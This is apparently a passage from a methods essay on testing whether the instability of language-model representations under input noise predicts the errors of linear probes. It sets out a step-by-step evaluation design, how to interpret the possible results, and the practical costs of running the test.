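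Pooling datasets can make instability appear to predict errors even when it doesn't within any single dataset. Suppose a probe has an error rate of 5% on dataset A and 20% on dataset B, and the datasets are the same size. Suppose also that every input in A is more stable than every input in B, but that instability is unrelated to error within each dataset. The AUROC for predicting errors from instability is then 0.5 within each dataset but about 0.67 when they are pooled. Researchers should therefore calculate the AUROC within each dataset.

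Pooling different kinds of noise is equally risky. Raju compared Shesha with a standard similarity measure under various transformations of the representations. The two measures correlated at +0.75 under most transformations but at −0.47 under one other, so a pooled correlation would mainly depend on how many of each kind the sample included.

### A test that would answer the question

The following test measures whether instability improves predictions of a probe's errors. It starts with a probe that distinguishes nouns from verbs, because annotated text supplies the labels and many words can be either.

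1. Choose a model with public training text, such as OLMo, so that word counts are exact. Write down the layer, token, type of probe, noise sizes and analysis before looking at any final results.
2. Divide the words, not just the sentences, into four groups: one to train the probe, one to choose any remaining settings, one to fit the error predictor and one for the final test. Nguyen and colleagues split their verbs in a similar way, so that none appeared in more than one group.
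3. Train the probe, and check that the final group is large and difficult enough to produce several hundred errors.
4. Make about 30 copies of each sentence for each type and size of noise. Include both kinds of typo, unusual splits, paraphrases and embedding noise. Put typos in the target word in some copies and in neighbouring words in others.
5. Measure total instability as the average distance moved after standardizing, and instability along w as the average size of w·(h′ − h). Compute each measure separately on two halves of the copies. If the halves disagree about which inputs are unstable, use more copies.
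6. Record four baselines from the original sentence: the probe's margin, the logarithm of the word's count, its number of tokens and the sentence's perplexity.
7. Using the third group of words, fit one statistical model that predicts probe errors from the baselines and another that also uses instability. On the final group, compute

added AUROC = AUROC(baselines and instability) − AUROC(baselines alone)

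8. Draw words at random with replacement, keeping all the occurrences of each word together, and recompute the difference. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.
9. Repeat the whole test with another task, such as separating true statements from false ones, and with models that use different tokenizers.

The flip rate would be a poor measure of instability in this test because it already depends on the margin. The baseline model should also allow the error rate to fall along a curve as the margin grows. If it allows only a straight line, instability may appear to add information only because it corrects for the poor fit.

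Probe tests would benefit from a control used by Nguyen and colleagues, who compared each negation direction with random directions of the same length. The random directions never added a "not" and removed one in at most 8% of cases. Researchers could likewise measure movement along random directions as well as along w. If movement along the random directions predicts errors equally well, the result has little to do with the information the probe uses.

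### Which results would support or refute the claim

An added AUROC can be real but too small to matter, so researchers should also choose a minimum useful gain in advance. I would suggest 0.02, since the gain in the most direct test on images was only 0.003. The results could then have the following meanings:

| Result on the final group of words | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Instability alone has an AUROC close to 0.5 | The claim fails for this noise and task |
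| Instability predicts errors alone but adds nothing to word count, token count and perplexity | Rarity probably explains the link |
| Instability adds to those three but not to the margin | The link is real, but the margin makes the test unnecessary |
| Only movement along w adds to all four baselines | A narrower claim holds, about movement that affects the probe |
| Total instability adds to all four baselines | The claim holds for this noise and task |

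The perturbation test would have strong support if it produced a gain of at least 0.02, with an interval above zero, on most of the tasks and models and with realistic typos. It would not be worth using if the whole interval lay below 0.02 in nearly every case. An interval from −0.01 to 0.05 would be inconclusive.

A negative result counts only if the test could have found an effect. One test in the moral-knowledge study could not. Reblitz-Richardson checked whether the six moral concerns form two groups of three, as a psychological theory predicts, by comparing that grouping with every other possible one. There are only ten ways to divide six items into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. To avoid this problem, researchers can add an artificial link of the minimum useful size to their data and check how often the test finds it.

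### Using the test in practice

Checking the margin takes almost no extra computation because the probe has already computed the score. Testing 20 noisy copies of a message requires 20 more runs of the language model, or at least of the layers up to the probe. Adding Gaussian noise of a fixed size directly to the representation avoids these runs but gives the same ranking as the margin. An operator should therefore start with the margin and add noisy runs only if they have improved error detection on labelled messages of the same kind.

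Testing only uncertain cases reduces the number of runs. If 10% of messages have small margins and the operator tests 20 copies of each, the average falls from 21 runs per message to three. But this misses confident mistakes. Corrupted or deliberately manipulated messages are a better reason for extra runs, since their margins may be misleading. Correcting a message's spelling and running the probe again takes only one more run.

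A prediction that passes the test can still be wrong, because the probe may make the same mistake on every noisy copy. The prediction may also be unstable, since a message whose prediction flips in 14% of noisy copies has about a 5% chance of showing no flips in 20. An attacker can also search for the rare edit that changes the prediction.

To find out how often passed predictions are wrong, an operator has to check some of them against correct labels. If 300 randomly chosen predictions are all correct, the error rate among passed predictions is probably below 1%, as long as new messages resemble those in the sample.
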